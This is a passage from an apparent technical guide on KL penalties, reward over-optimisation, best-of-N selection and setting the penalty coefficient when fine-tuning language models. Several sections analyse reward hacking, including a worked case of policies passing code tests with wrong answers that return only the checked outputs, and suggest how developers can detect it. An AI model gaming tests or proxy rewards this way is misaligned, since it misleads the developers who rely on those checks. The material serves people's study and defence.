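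Many recipes have dropped the penalty but kept limits of this kind. Lambert notes that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no penalty but still ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training and generating models. He considers this drift between the two models the main difficulty for agents that use tools over many turns. In his team's TMax recipe, instability was absent below five turns and increased beyond ten.

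### How small steps add up

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total change. With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 1% and rises by 20% with every batch reaches 38% after 20 batches without triggering the clip.

Many small updates can move the policy much further from the reference model than the sum of their KL values, because KL grows with the square of the distance. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve and each step moves the policy 0.01 nats in the direction of higher reward. One step raises the average reward by 0.14 standard deviations. After 30 steps, the average has risen by 4.2 standard deviations and the policy is 9 nats from the reference, although the KLs of the separate steps add up to only 0.3 nats. If the steps were in unrelated directions, the policy would end up about 0.3 nats away. Reinforcement learning tends to push in a consistent direction, so a tiny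 KL at every update is weak evidence that the policy is still close to the starting model.

A penalty on divergence from the reference model does not directly limit how much a single update changes the policy. If the reference opens its answers equally often with "Sure" and "Certainly", a policy that always uses "Sure" has the same KL divergence from it as one that always uses "Certainly". An update that switched the policy from one to the other would leave the penalty unchanged, even though the samples collected before the update would contain no example of the new opening.

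Zhang and colleagues replace the reference model with the current policy after a set number of updates, or when the average KL per token passes a target. The penalty then restrains the policy only between replacements, so the policy's total distance from the original model can keep growing.

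## Finding the point where more divergence stops helping

Many small updates can move a policy far from its reference model. That distance need not do any harm if the reward is perfect, but when the reward is a proxy, true reward typically rises at first, levels off, and then falls as the policy over-optimises the proxy. The divergence at which true reward peaks is therefore the most worth allowing.

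### Measuring the peak with a stand-in for people

Tracing such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point needs fresh comparisons. In 2022 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

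The gold scores followed simple formulas in d = √KL:

best-of-N: gain = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold for very small divergences.

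The peak is where the derivative is zero. For best-of-N this means α − 2βd = 0, and for reinforcement learning α − β − β ln d = 0.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

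The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak hard to predict from the early part of a run. If α/β is estimated at 2.5, the predicted peak is at 20 nats, but if the true β is 10% smaller, the peak is at 35 nats. The same error would move the best-of-N peak by only 23%.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both to achieve the same gain and to over-optimise. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL budget that suits best-of-N is therefore likely to be too small for reinforcement learning.

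Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but not the gold reward. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

The position of the peak seemed to depend mainly on the reward model. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak at a higher KL and a higher gold score. The team tried only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

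### Why true reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses for their proxy reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the gain that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, true reward rises half as much as proxy reward. This ratio stays the same however far optimisation goes, so true reward would keep rising.

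Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length has stopped helping.

This explanation suggests refitting the reward model during training, on responses from the current policy. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, their formula becomes

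gain = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Each round repeats the steep early part of the curve. By this calculation, four rounds would make the peak four times as high, but that growth can't continue for many rounds. The calculation also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds.

The main limitation of these experiments is that the gold model is itself a stand-in for what people want. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so they miss any errors in the gold model itself.

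### How the peak moves with more preference data

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. More comparisons gave higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a formula in which the best achievable gain grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

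They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is a valid answer to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that has seen the comparisons must choose a valid answer while staying within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its gain obeys

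gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K is the square-root bound for normal rewards. The limit from M comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are valid answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of any other response is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best response in the data. Even if the rewards of those responses were known exactly, the expected reward of the best would exceed the average by at most σ · √(2 ln n), the bound for n normal draws.

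If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and increasing the divergence budget beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise that limit. With a thousand times as much data, the limit rises to only 5.4σ, reached at 14.5 nats.

Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses comes close to the limit. This method makes full use of a budget of about ln(p√(2M)) nats, which grows half as fast with ln M as the upper limit does. The useful budget should therefore grow by between 1.2 and 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. Because p is unknown in practice, the rule is better for predicting how far the peak will move than for predicting where it is.

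In the theoretical model, divergence beyond this point is wasted but not harmful. The proof uses an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the data, and a policy can't over-optimise such a proxy. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, so extra divergence can be harmful when training against them.

To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts. They also reweighted the same samples towards the tilted distribution. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any setting, then fitted curves to these peaks.

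With noise-free labels, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noise-free ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, M explained 57% of the variation and √M explained 80%.

The evidence is therefore good for a logarithmic form but weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) differs from a straight line in ln M by at most about 4% of its range, so the two are hard to tell apart. The square root did fit better for the larger proxies when the labels were noise-free.

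The experiment also differs from the theory in that each response appeared in only one comparison. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, the only evidence about a response would be whether it won that comparison. Winning raises a response's expected reward by 0.56σ, however large M is. Any larger gain, and any gain at all on new prompts, depends on the reward model generalising from one response to others, which the theory represents only through p. The number of comparisons also grew only with the number of prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

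The fits concern the height of the peak. The rule that the budget should grow with ln M comes from the theory, and the team did not test it by training policies.

### Why there is usually one peak

A search for the peak is much easier if there is only one. Suppose that 18% of a reference model's answers are correct. The reward model ranks them above most wrong answers, but below a further 2% of answers that are wrong and look impressive. Best-of-N succeeds when its samples include a correct answer and none of the impressive ones, which has a probability of

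0.98^N − 0.80^N

The success rate is 18% for one sample, 72% for 12 and 27% for 64. The proxy reward rises throughout.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, set out to prove that this shape is general. Rank the reference's responses by proxy reward from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average true reward at rank u. Best-of-N returns a response of rank u with density N · u^(N−1), so its expected true reward is

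f(N) = ∫ g(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

If g rises and then falls, as in the example, f has at most one peak. As u increases, g(u) crosses any level c at most twice, first upwards and then downwards. Karlin's variation-diminishing theorem, which applies to weights of the form u^(N−1), implies that f(N) can't cross c more often than g does, and that if f also crosses twice, it does so in the same order. If f had two peaks, there would be a dip between them, and f would cross downwards and then upwards through a level just above the bottom of the dip, which the theorem rules out.

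Khalaf and colleagues state the result for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that broadly. If g has several ups and downs, f can too. Suppose that responses are good if they rank between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.9 and 0.99, and bad otherwise. The success rate of best-of-N is then 0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N. It falls from 59% at N = 1 to 37% at N = 3, rises to 71% at N = 25 and then falls again. A developer who stopped at the first decline would conclude that selection doesn't help.

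When there is a single peak, the derivative of f locates it:

∫ g(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The bracket is positive for ranks above exp(−1/N) and negative for ranks below it, so a small increase in N moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones. At the peak, this shift no longer changes the average true reward. The team's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation using a set of responses with both proxy and true scores.

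The condition is even simpler for soft best-of-N when it weights candidates by exp(λu), where u is a candidate's proxy rank and λ sets how strongly the method favours high ranks. At the best λ, proxy rank and true reward have zero covariance among the returned responses, so higher-ranked responses no longer tend to have higher true reward.

Best-of-Poisson allows the same tuning with a single continuous setting, μ. It draws one response plus a random number of extra ones from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and returns the response with the highest proxy reward. The result has a rank below u only if the first draw and all the extra ones do, which has probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives the density

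(1 + μu) · exp(μ(u − 1))

Tilting produces the exponential factor when the reward is the rank u and the penalty coefficient is 1/μ. The other factor varies slowly. Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted distribution with the same expected rank. Best-of-Poisson can also reach any divergence between zero and 0.19 nats, whereas ordinary best-of-N jumps from one to the other between N = 1 and N = 2.

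Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods with proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model. With some proxies, gold reward had a clear peak, and tuning found it. Others disagreed with the gold model from the start, so the best choice was the reference model. In a separate test with an artificial proxy that misranked only the top 5% of responses, a tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

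### Whether a different selection rule would do better

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that another way of choosing among the samples can beat best-of-N, even when N is chosen optimally. However, Sriraman and Block defend best-of-N under different assumptions.

Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference's samples. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so its own average squared error is at most N · ε². A larger N also makes it more likely that the samples include a response as good as those of some better target policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target by at most

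C/N + √N · ε

where C is the ratio of the target's probability to the reference's, averaged over the target's responses. The best N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of about (C · ε²)^(1/3). The best guarantee for any rule is about √C · ε. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, these come to 0.07 and 0.02. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N really does have the slower dependence on ε.

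Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one on χ² divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. This limits the effect of errors directly, since a policy's average error is at most ε times the square root of its average ratio. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

(r − λ)/β

or by zero if this is negative, where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Reward thus enters linearly, whereas under KL it enters through an exponential. At β = 0.5, if one response scores 10 points more than another, KL makes its multiplier about 500 million times as large. Under χ², its multiplier is larger by only 20. A single overrated response therefore has much less influence.

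Huang and colleagues approximate this policy without training. They draw samples to estimate λ, then draw more and accept each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Because β alone controls how strongly divergence is penalized, a larger N only improves the approximation. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the χ² method levelled off. However, the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

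The analyses differ in what they measure:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Expected true reward | Win rate against the reference |
| Reward model error | Average squared difference in scores | How often it ranks two reference samples wrongly |
| Distance to the target policy | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of M times the reference's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can be suboptimal | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |

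The choice between expected reward and win rate matters most. In the cases that hurt best-of-N, the proxy is wrong about a few rare responses that make a large difference to expected reward. These responses barely affect win rate. If a policy gives a terrible answer 1% of the time, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however terrible the answer is. The favourable result for best-of-N is therefore a reasonable guide for chatbot style, where people compare answers in pairs, but it is less reassuring for medical advice, where one disaster may outweigh many small improvements.

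The measures agree when rewards are right-or-wrong, and a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal by both. Huang and colleagues also find that best-of-N is close to optimal when each response's probability under the target policy is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference.

Neither analysis protects a developer who sets N too high. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that returns a random response from the top 1/M of the samples. With M = 10 and 200 samples, it picks one of the best 20. As the number of samples grows, the variant's output distribution approaches the reference model restricted to its top tenth of responses, which has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the full reference model. The developer still has to choose M, which sets the divergence, but extra samples only make the method more accurate.

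### When a small divergence gives no protection

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose and then fell as KL increased, so a limit on KL could stop training before the decline. Such a limit does not protect against the heavy-tailed reward errors mentioned earlier.

To show why, Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true reward plus an error. To raise the average proxy reward by c, a policy can give a total probability of c/t to responses whose scores are above some very high value t. If the reference gives those responses a probability of q, the cost is about

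KL ≈ (c/t) · ln((c/t)/q)

An error is heavy-tailed if q shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The logarithm then grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero. For example, suppose q = 1/t², c = 1 and t is one million. The policy gives these responses a probability of one in a million, which takes about 0.00001 nats of divergence. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 1, but true reward barely changes because the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time.

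When scores are normally distributed, the same strategy is inefficient. Giving a probability of 0.1 to scores more than 10 standard deviations above the mean requires about 5 nats of divergence, whereas the tilted distribution achieves the same one-standard-deviation gain in mean score with 0.5 nats.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, lowering the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent in practice. For instance, if a reward model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects quality. Light tails therefore rule out this failure, but not over-optimisation in general.

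Their evidence that existing reward models have light tails includes the scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, which looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so unlikely under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would increase the divergence from that model by 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

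Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. Developers can also compare the mean and median proxy reward during training. If the mean rises but the median doesn't, that suggests a few extreme scores are responsible for the increase.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses to a prompt score close to 1. They argue for cautious, χ²-like selection on such prompts and for bolder selection where high scores are rare. Their method estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule to match. They report that it outperforms fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

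### Rewards from automatic checks

The curves above come from learned reward models and don't apply directly to verifiable rewards. A check usually gives every passing response the same score, which changes how reward gaming arises.

Suppose a program tests code. Of the reference model's answers, 20% are correct and pass, 1% are wrong but pass, perhaps because they return only the outputs the tests check for, and 79% fail. Tilting and best-of-N both raise the pass rate without changing the relative odds of the passing answers. The true success rate therefore rises steadily toward 20/21, or about 95%, as the pass rate approaches 100%. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of answers are correct and 1% are wrong but pass, the true success rate can't exceed about 9%. The measured reward would be nearly perfect in both cases.

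Training may not preserve those odds. Without a penalty, it may settle on a policy that always games the tests. On the easier problem, the reference restricted to passing answers has a KL of 1.6 nats, while a policy that only games the tests has a KL of at least 4.6. If KL keeps growing after the pass rate has levelled off, the policy is shifting probability among passing answers, and someone should read a few of them. On the harder problem the figures are 4.5 and 4.6 nats, so KL is almost useless as a warning of gaming. Problems that the reference hardly ever solves honestly therefore need the closest inspection, ideally with extra tests not used in training.

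### Locating the peak with a held-out evaluator

Finding the peak takes a second source of scores that the optimisation never uses. This evaluator could be human judges, a much larger reward model or a stricter set of tests. For best-of-N, the procedure is:

1. Set aside two groups of prompts, one for choosing N and one for confirming the choice.
2. For each prompt in the first group, draw a pool of m responses from the reference, with m well above the largest N of interest. Score them with the proxy and the evaluator.
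3. Sort each pool from lowest to highest proxy reward. The response in position i is the best of N random members of the pool with probability C(i − 1, N − 1)/C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Average the evaluator's scores with these weights, then average over prompts.
4. Repeat for many values of N, including some well beyond the first decline, since there may be more than one peak.
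5. Choose the smallest N whose score is within the sampling error of the highest. The highest estimate is partly luck, and a smaller N also costs less.
6. Measure the gain again on the second group of prompts.

When N is large, nearly all the weight falls on the top-ranked responses. For N = 64, the top 5% of responses get 96% of it. If human judgements are expensive, most of them should go to these top responses, with enough on lower-ranked ones to cover small values of N.

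The same scored pool can be used to set more than one parameter. Wang and colleagues combine the reference model's log-probability with the scores of several other models and adjust the weight of each to maximise the evaluator's score on a small set of prompts. A weight can become negative if a proxy's scores tend to fall as the evaluator's rise. Because the best weights are sometimes infinite, the method can include a small penalty on large weights.

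For reinforcement learning, the points on the curve are checkpoints. A developer can save them at regular intervals of √KL, sample responses to the held-out prompts from each, and plot the evaluator's score against the measured KL. The run should continue past the apparent peak, because a fitted formula is unreliable beyond the range of KL measured. If the evaluator is a model, it may share the proxy's mistakes, so human raters should compare some responses from checkpoints on either side of the peak.

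The peak depends on the reward model, the reference model and the prompts, so a change in any of them calls for a new search. If the only change is ten times as many comparisons, the theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests starting that search one or two nats beyond the old peak.

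## Setting the penalty coefficient and choosing the reference

A held-out evaluator can show how much divergence is worth allowing, but most training code takes a penalty coefficient β rather than a divergence in nats. The β that produces a given divergence depends on the size of the rewards, how the code averages them, and which model is the reference.

### The reward's scale

Multiplying every reward by c changes the objective to

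c · r − β · KL = c · (r − (β/c) · KL)

The factor outside the bracket doesn't affect which policy is best, so doubling every reward gives the same best policy as halving β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, and the reward appears in the result only as reward divided by β. In the two-response example, a β of 0.5 gives 65% success when a correct answer earns 1. If a correct answer earned 2, the same β would give 93%.

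A published coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference, so a budget of K nats needs

β = σ/√(2K)

For 10 nats, this is 0.22σ. A developer can estimate σ by scoring several reference responses to each of a few hundred prompts. Only the spread within a prompt matters, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes nothing.

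Published coefficients are usually much smaller than this formula suggests. With σ = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives a divergence of 200 nats and a gain of 20 standard deviations, far beyond the range any real reward model has been fitted to. Runs with such coefficients probably end long before the penalty balances the reward, because the reward levels off or the developer stops them. Bai and colleagues, who used 0.001 for their 2022 chatbot, thought the penalty had very little effect and might be unnecessary. At a divergence of 100 nats, their penalty subtracts only 0.1 from the reward, and people prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher only about 52% of the time.

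### Normalised rewards

Many recipes rescale rewards before training on them. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) standardised the reward model's scores, partly to balance them against the penalty. Dividing all scores by one number makes it easier to reuse the penalty coefficient β with another reward model.

Dividing by a different number for each prompt changes the tradeoff itself. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, uses the usual GRPO advantage:

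advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

For a right-or-wrong reward with success rate s, the reward's standard deviation is about √(s(1 − s)). It is 0.5 when half the responses succeed and 0.1 when 1% or 99% do. If the penalty is in the loss, dividing by the standard deviation increases the reward's effect but not the penalty's. A given β is then about five times weaker relative to the reward on a prompt with 1% success than on one with 50%.

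The effect also grows during training. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, training without division by the standard deviation settles at 65% success. The division gives the reward more weight as success rises above 50%, because the standard deviation shrinks. For groups of 32 responses and a penalty with the correct gradient, the reward and penalty balance only above 99.9% success.

Putting the penalty inside the reward avoids this, because the division then rescales the reward and the penalty together. Leaving out the division also avoids it, as *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does in its recipe for terminal agents. Neither Tmax nor GLM-5 has a KL penalty, but adding one with the same β to both would restrain them by different amounts.

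### Response length and averaging

*REBEL* (2024) trains models to summarise Reddit posts and subtracts 0.05 times the log-ratio of the whole response from the reward. This penalty grows with response length. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 nats per token, a 50-token summary loses 0.025 points, while a 10,000-token solution to a mathematics problem would lose 5 points, more than the 1 point given for a correct answer. Limiting that loss to 0.025 points would require lowering β from 0.05 to 0.00025. This is probably one reason why coefficients for long reasoning tend to be smaller than those for summaries.

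Some code subtracts β times the average KL per token instead of the total KL. For a response of T tokens, this is equivalent to a coefficient of β/T on the total, so a β of 0.05 becomes 0.0001 at 500 tokens. Averaging also changes the effect of length, because the policy can lower a penalty on the total by writing less, but can lower a penalty on the average by adding text where its predictions closely match the reference's.

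GRPO divides both the advantage term and the penalty by the response's length. This keeps their balance within a response the same, but each token of a short response counts for more than each token of a long one. GLM-5 averages this way, while TMax gives every token in the batch equal weight. A developer who moves a coefficient from one codebase to another has to check that each codebase averages the penalty the same way it averages the reward.

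### Different prompts, different divergence

Even with a fixed reward scale and fixed averaging, the same β moves the policy by different amounts on different prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy has these KL divergences from the reference, in nats:

| Reference's success rate | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.56 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.11 |

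With the stronger penalty, the policy stays close to the reference on the hardest problems, and its success rate on them rises only from 1% to 7%. Those are the problems where it diverges most under the weaker penalty. Changing the mix of prompts can therefore change a run's average KL even if β stays the same.

A single β gives the highest average reward for a given average KL if the rewards are equally reliable on every prompt, so these differences are not a fault in themselves. The main reason to use more than one β is that rewards are often more reliable on some prompts than on others.

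### Sweeping β and plotting reward against KL

The most informative way to choose β is to train with several values, spaced by a factor of two or three, and plot each run's proxy reward and held-out evaluator score against its measured KL. Comparing runs by measured KL avoids the problems with scale and averaging, since two runs at 8 nats have moved equally far from the reference whatever their coefficients.

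The sweep can also show whether the penalty determined where the runs stopped. β is the slope of the reward-divergence frontier, so the line joining two neighbouring runs on the frontier has a slope between their two coefficients. In the normal-reward example, the run at β = 1 gains 1 at 0.5 nats and the run at β = 0.5 gains 2 at 2 nats, so the slope between them is 0.67. If the measured slope is 0.2 between runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.005, further divergence was still adding far more reward than the penalty subtracted. Those runs stopped for some other reason, such as reaching the step limit, and changing β slightly would make little difference.

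Sweeping β is expensive. Ivison and colleagues typically used eight nodes of H100 processors for two to three days per run. They estimated that renting sandboxes, the isolated machines the agent works in, would cost about $3,150 for one run of their 9-billion-parameter model. Trying five values of β would cost over $15,000 for sandboxes alone. A developer can sweep with a smaller model or a shorter run, but the best β may differ from that of the full run if response length or the reference's success rate differs.

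### Aiming for a KL target

Ziegler and colleagues avoided some of this work in 2019 by choosing a target KL and letting a controller adjust β. After each batch, it computes

error = clip((measured KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the measured KL were 6.6, β would rise by 1%. The clip keeps one unusual batch from changing β by more than 2% in either direction.

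A KL target doesn't depend on the reward's scale. If every reward doubles, KL starts to exceed the target and the controller raises β until β has roughly doubled too. Runs with different reward models also end at similar divergences, which makes them easier to compare.

The controller adjusts β slowly, however. Doubling β takes 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes 117, so if β starts too low, the policy may be far past the target before the penalty is large enough to restrain it.

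The controller can also nearly eliminate the penalty when maximizing the reward requires less divergence than the target. If the reference succeeds 20% of the time, a policy can always succeed with a KL of only 1.6 nats. With a 6-nat target, KL would stay below the target and β would fall by 2% at every update, to about 0.2% of its starting value after 300 updates. The policy could then drift with almost no penalty, and the controller wouldn't raise β until KL exceeded the target. A minimum value for β prevents this.

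### Fixed small values and separate domains

The simplest choice is a small fixed β, such as 0.001. If a correct answer earns 1, the penalty can hardly affect a change that turns wrong answers into correct ones, since even a divergence of 100 nats adds a penalty of only 0.1. It mainly affects drift that earns no reward, because no gain in reward offsets the penalty there, but it may still be too small to matter beside the noise in the updates. For example, always opening with "Sure" instead of choosing equally between "Sure" and "Certainly" would add a penalty of only 0.0007.

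A developer training on several kinds of task can set β separately for each. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that mathematics did well with a weak penalty or none. This fits the idea that a penalty is most useful where the reward is least reliable, which may be the case when a learned reward model scores style. Putting the rewards on a common scale first keeps differences in scale from being mixed up with the intended differences in penalty strength.

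### Changing the strength after training

A developer can also train once and change the strength when generating text. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. At each position, they mix the scores that the two models give to every possible next token:

mixed score = (1 − λ) · reference's score + λ · trained model's score

Here λ is a number the developer chooses. These scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so mixing them multiplies powers of the two models' probabilities. If the trained model is the tilted distribution for β, applying the same mixture to whole responses gives

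π_ref^(1−λ) · (π_ref · exp(r/β))^λ = π_ref · exp(λ · r/β)

This is the tilted distribution for a coefficient of β/λ, before normalisation. In the two-response example, training at β = 0.5 gives a 65% success rate. With λ = 0.5, the mixture's success rate is 40%, as if β had been 1. With λ = 2, the mixture goes beyond the trained model and its success rate is 93%, as if β had been 0.25.

The result is exact for whole responses but only approximate when the mixing happens token by token. Suppose the reference is equally likely to choose a safe opening, which always leads to a reward of 0.5, or a risky one, which leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. A model trained at β = 0.25 chooses the risky opening 79% of the time. Mixing with λ = 0.5 lowers this to 66%, whereas training at β = 0.5 would give 61%. The two differ because mixing uses only how much the trained model favoured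 each opening at β = 0.25, not the rewards themselves.

Generating this way requires running both models for every token, which roughly doubles the compute. It is therefore most useful for testing many values of λ on held-out prompts without retraining for each one. The model can then be retrained at β/λ with the best λ. Since few real models reach the tilted distribution for their β, the retrained model may still differ from the mixture.

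### A fixed reference limits total drift

The usual reference is the checkpoint at which the training stage began. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with unreliable checks, shows how a penalty towards a fixed model acts. Let ℓ be the log-odds of a wrong answer under the policy, and ℓ_ref the same quantity under the reference. The penalty changes ℓ at a rate of

−β · (ℓ − ℓ_ref)

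The penalty acts like a spring, pulling the policy back harder the further it has moved from the reference. If the reward pushes the log-odds away from the reference at a constant rate g, the policy stops at a distance of g/β, however long training continues. With g = 1 and β = 0.5, the distance is 2, which is the natural log of the 7.39-fold change in odds in the two-response example.

That limit is a problem for long runs that are still improving. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps and found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss, leaving little room for further updates. They periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser. The earlier *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025) describes replacing the reference every 400 steps while training the reasoning model R1-Zero.

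### A refreshed reference limits the rate

Replacing the reference releases the spring. If each cycle of training reaches its best policy, the next cycle tilts that policy again, and after m cycles the result is

π_m ∝ π_ref · exp(m · r/β)

This is the best policy for a coefficient of β/m and the original reference. In the two-response example with β = 0.5, three cycles look like this:

| Cycle | Success rate | KL from the refreshed reference | KL from the original reference |
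|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 93% | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.04 | 1.54 |

The penalty still limits how far the policy moves in each cycle, but the total distance from the original model now depends on the number of cycles. If rewards were normally distributed, each cycle would end at a KL of σ²/(2β²) nats from where that cycle began, and the KL from the original model would grow with the square of the number of cycles.

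In the limiting case, the reference changes at every update. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a step, known as mirror descent, which moves toward higher reward but subtracts a KL-like term measured from the previous policy. This term controls the size of the step and does not depend on the policy at the start of training.

Refreshing the reference works well when the reward stays accurate as the policy changes. If the reward model is flawed, each refresh builds the mistakes of the previous cycle into the reference, and the penalty then discourages the policy from undoing them. A developer who refreshes the reference should keep the original checkpoint and measure KL from both the original and the current reference, because the logged KL from the current reference falls to zero at every refresh.

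A moving average of the policy's weights avoids these sudden drops. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses one as its reference. After each update, the reference moves a small fraction η of the way towards the policy. If we treat this as closing a fraction η of the gap in log-odds, and the reward pushes at rate g as before, the gap settles at g/(β + η) and the policy keeps moving at a rate of

g · η/(β + η)

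With η = 0, the reference is fixed and the policy eventually stops moving. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the policy moves at one sixth of its unpenalized speed for as long as the reward favors further movement. Averaging the reference therefore also limits the rate of drift rather than the total, but does so smoothly.

### Published coefficients

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early chat-style model. Later recipes have mostly used smaller coefficients, and several recent ones use none. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for terminal agents, derives the tilted distribution, but its training objective has no KL term.

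| Recipe | Coefficient | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| History | | |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 0.02 | Following instructions |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | 0.01 for the two smaller models, 0.005 for the two larger | Chat |
| *REBEL*, 2024 | 0.05 | Summaries |
| Current practice | | |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025 | 0.001, with a refreshed reference | Reasoning (R1-Zero) |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025 | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 | Reasoning, agents and chat |
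| *GLM-5*, 2026 | No KL term | Reasoning |
| Ivison and colleagues, 2026 | 0 | Terminal agents |
| *Terminal-RSI*, 2026 | 0 | Terminal agents |

In the GLM-5 report, training ignores a token if the training and generating software give it probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two. The report writes this limit as "β = 2", but this β is unrelated to KL.

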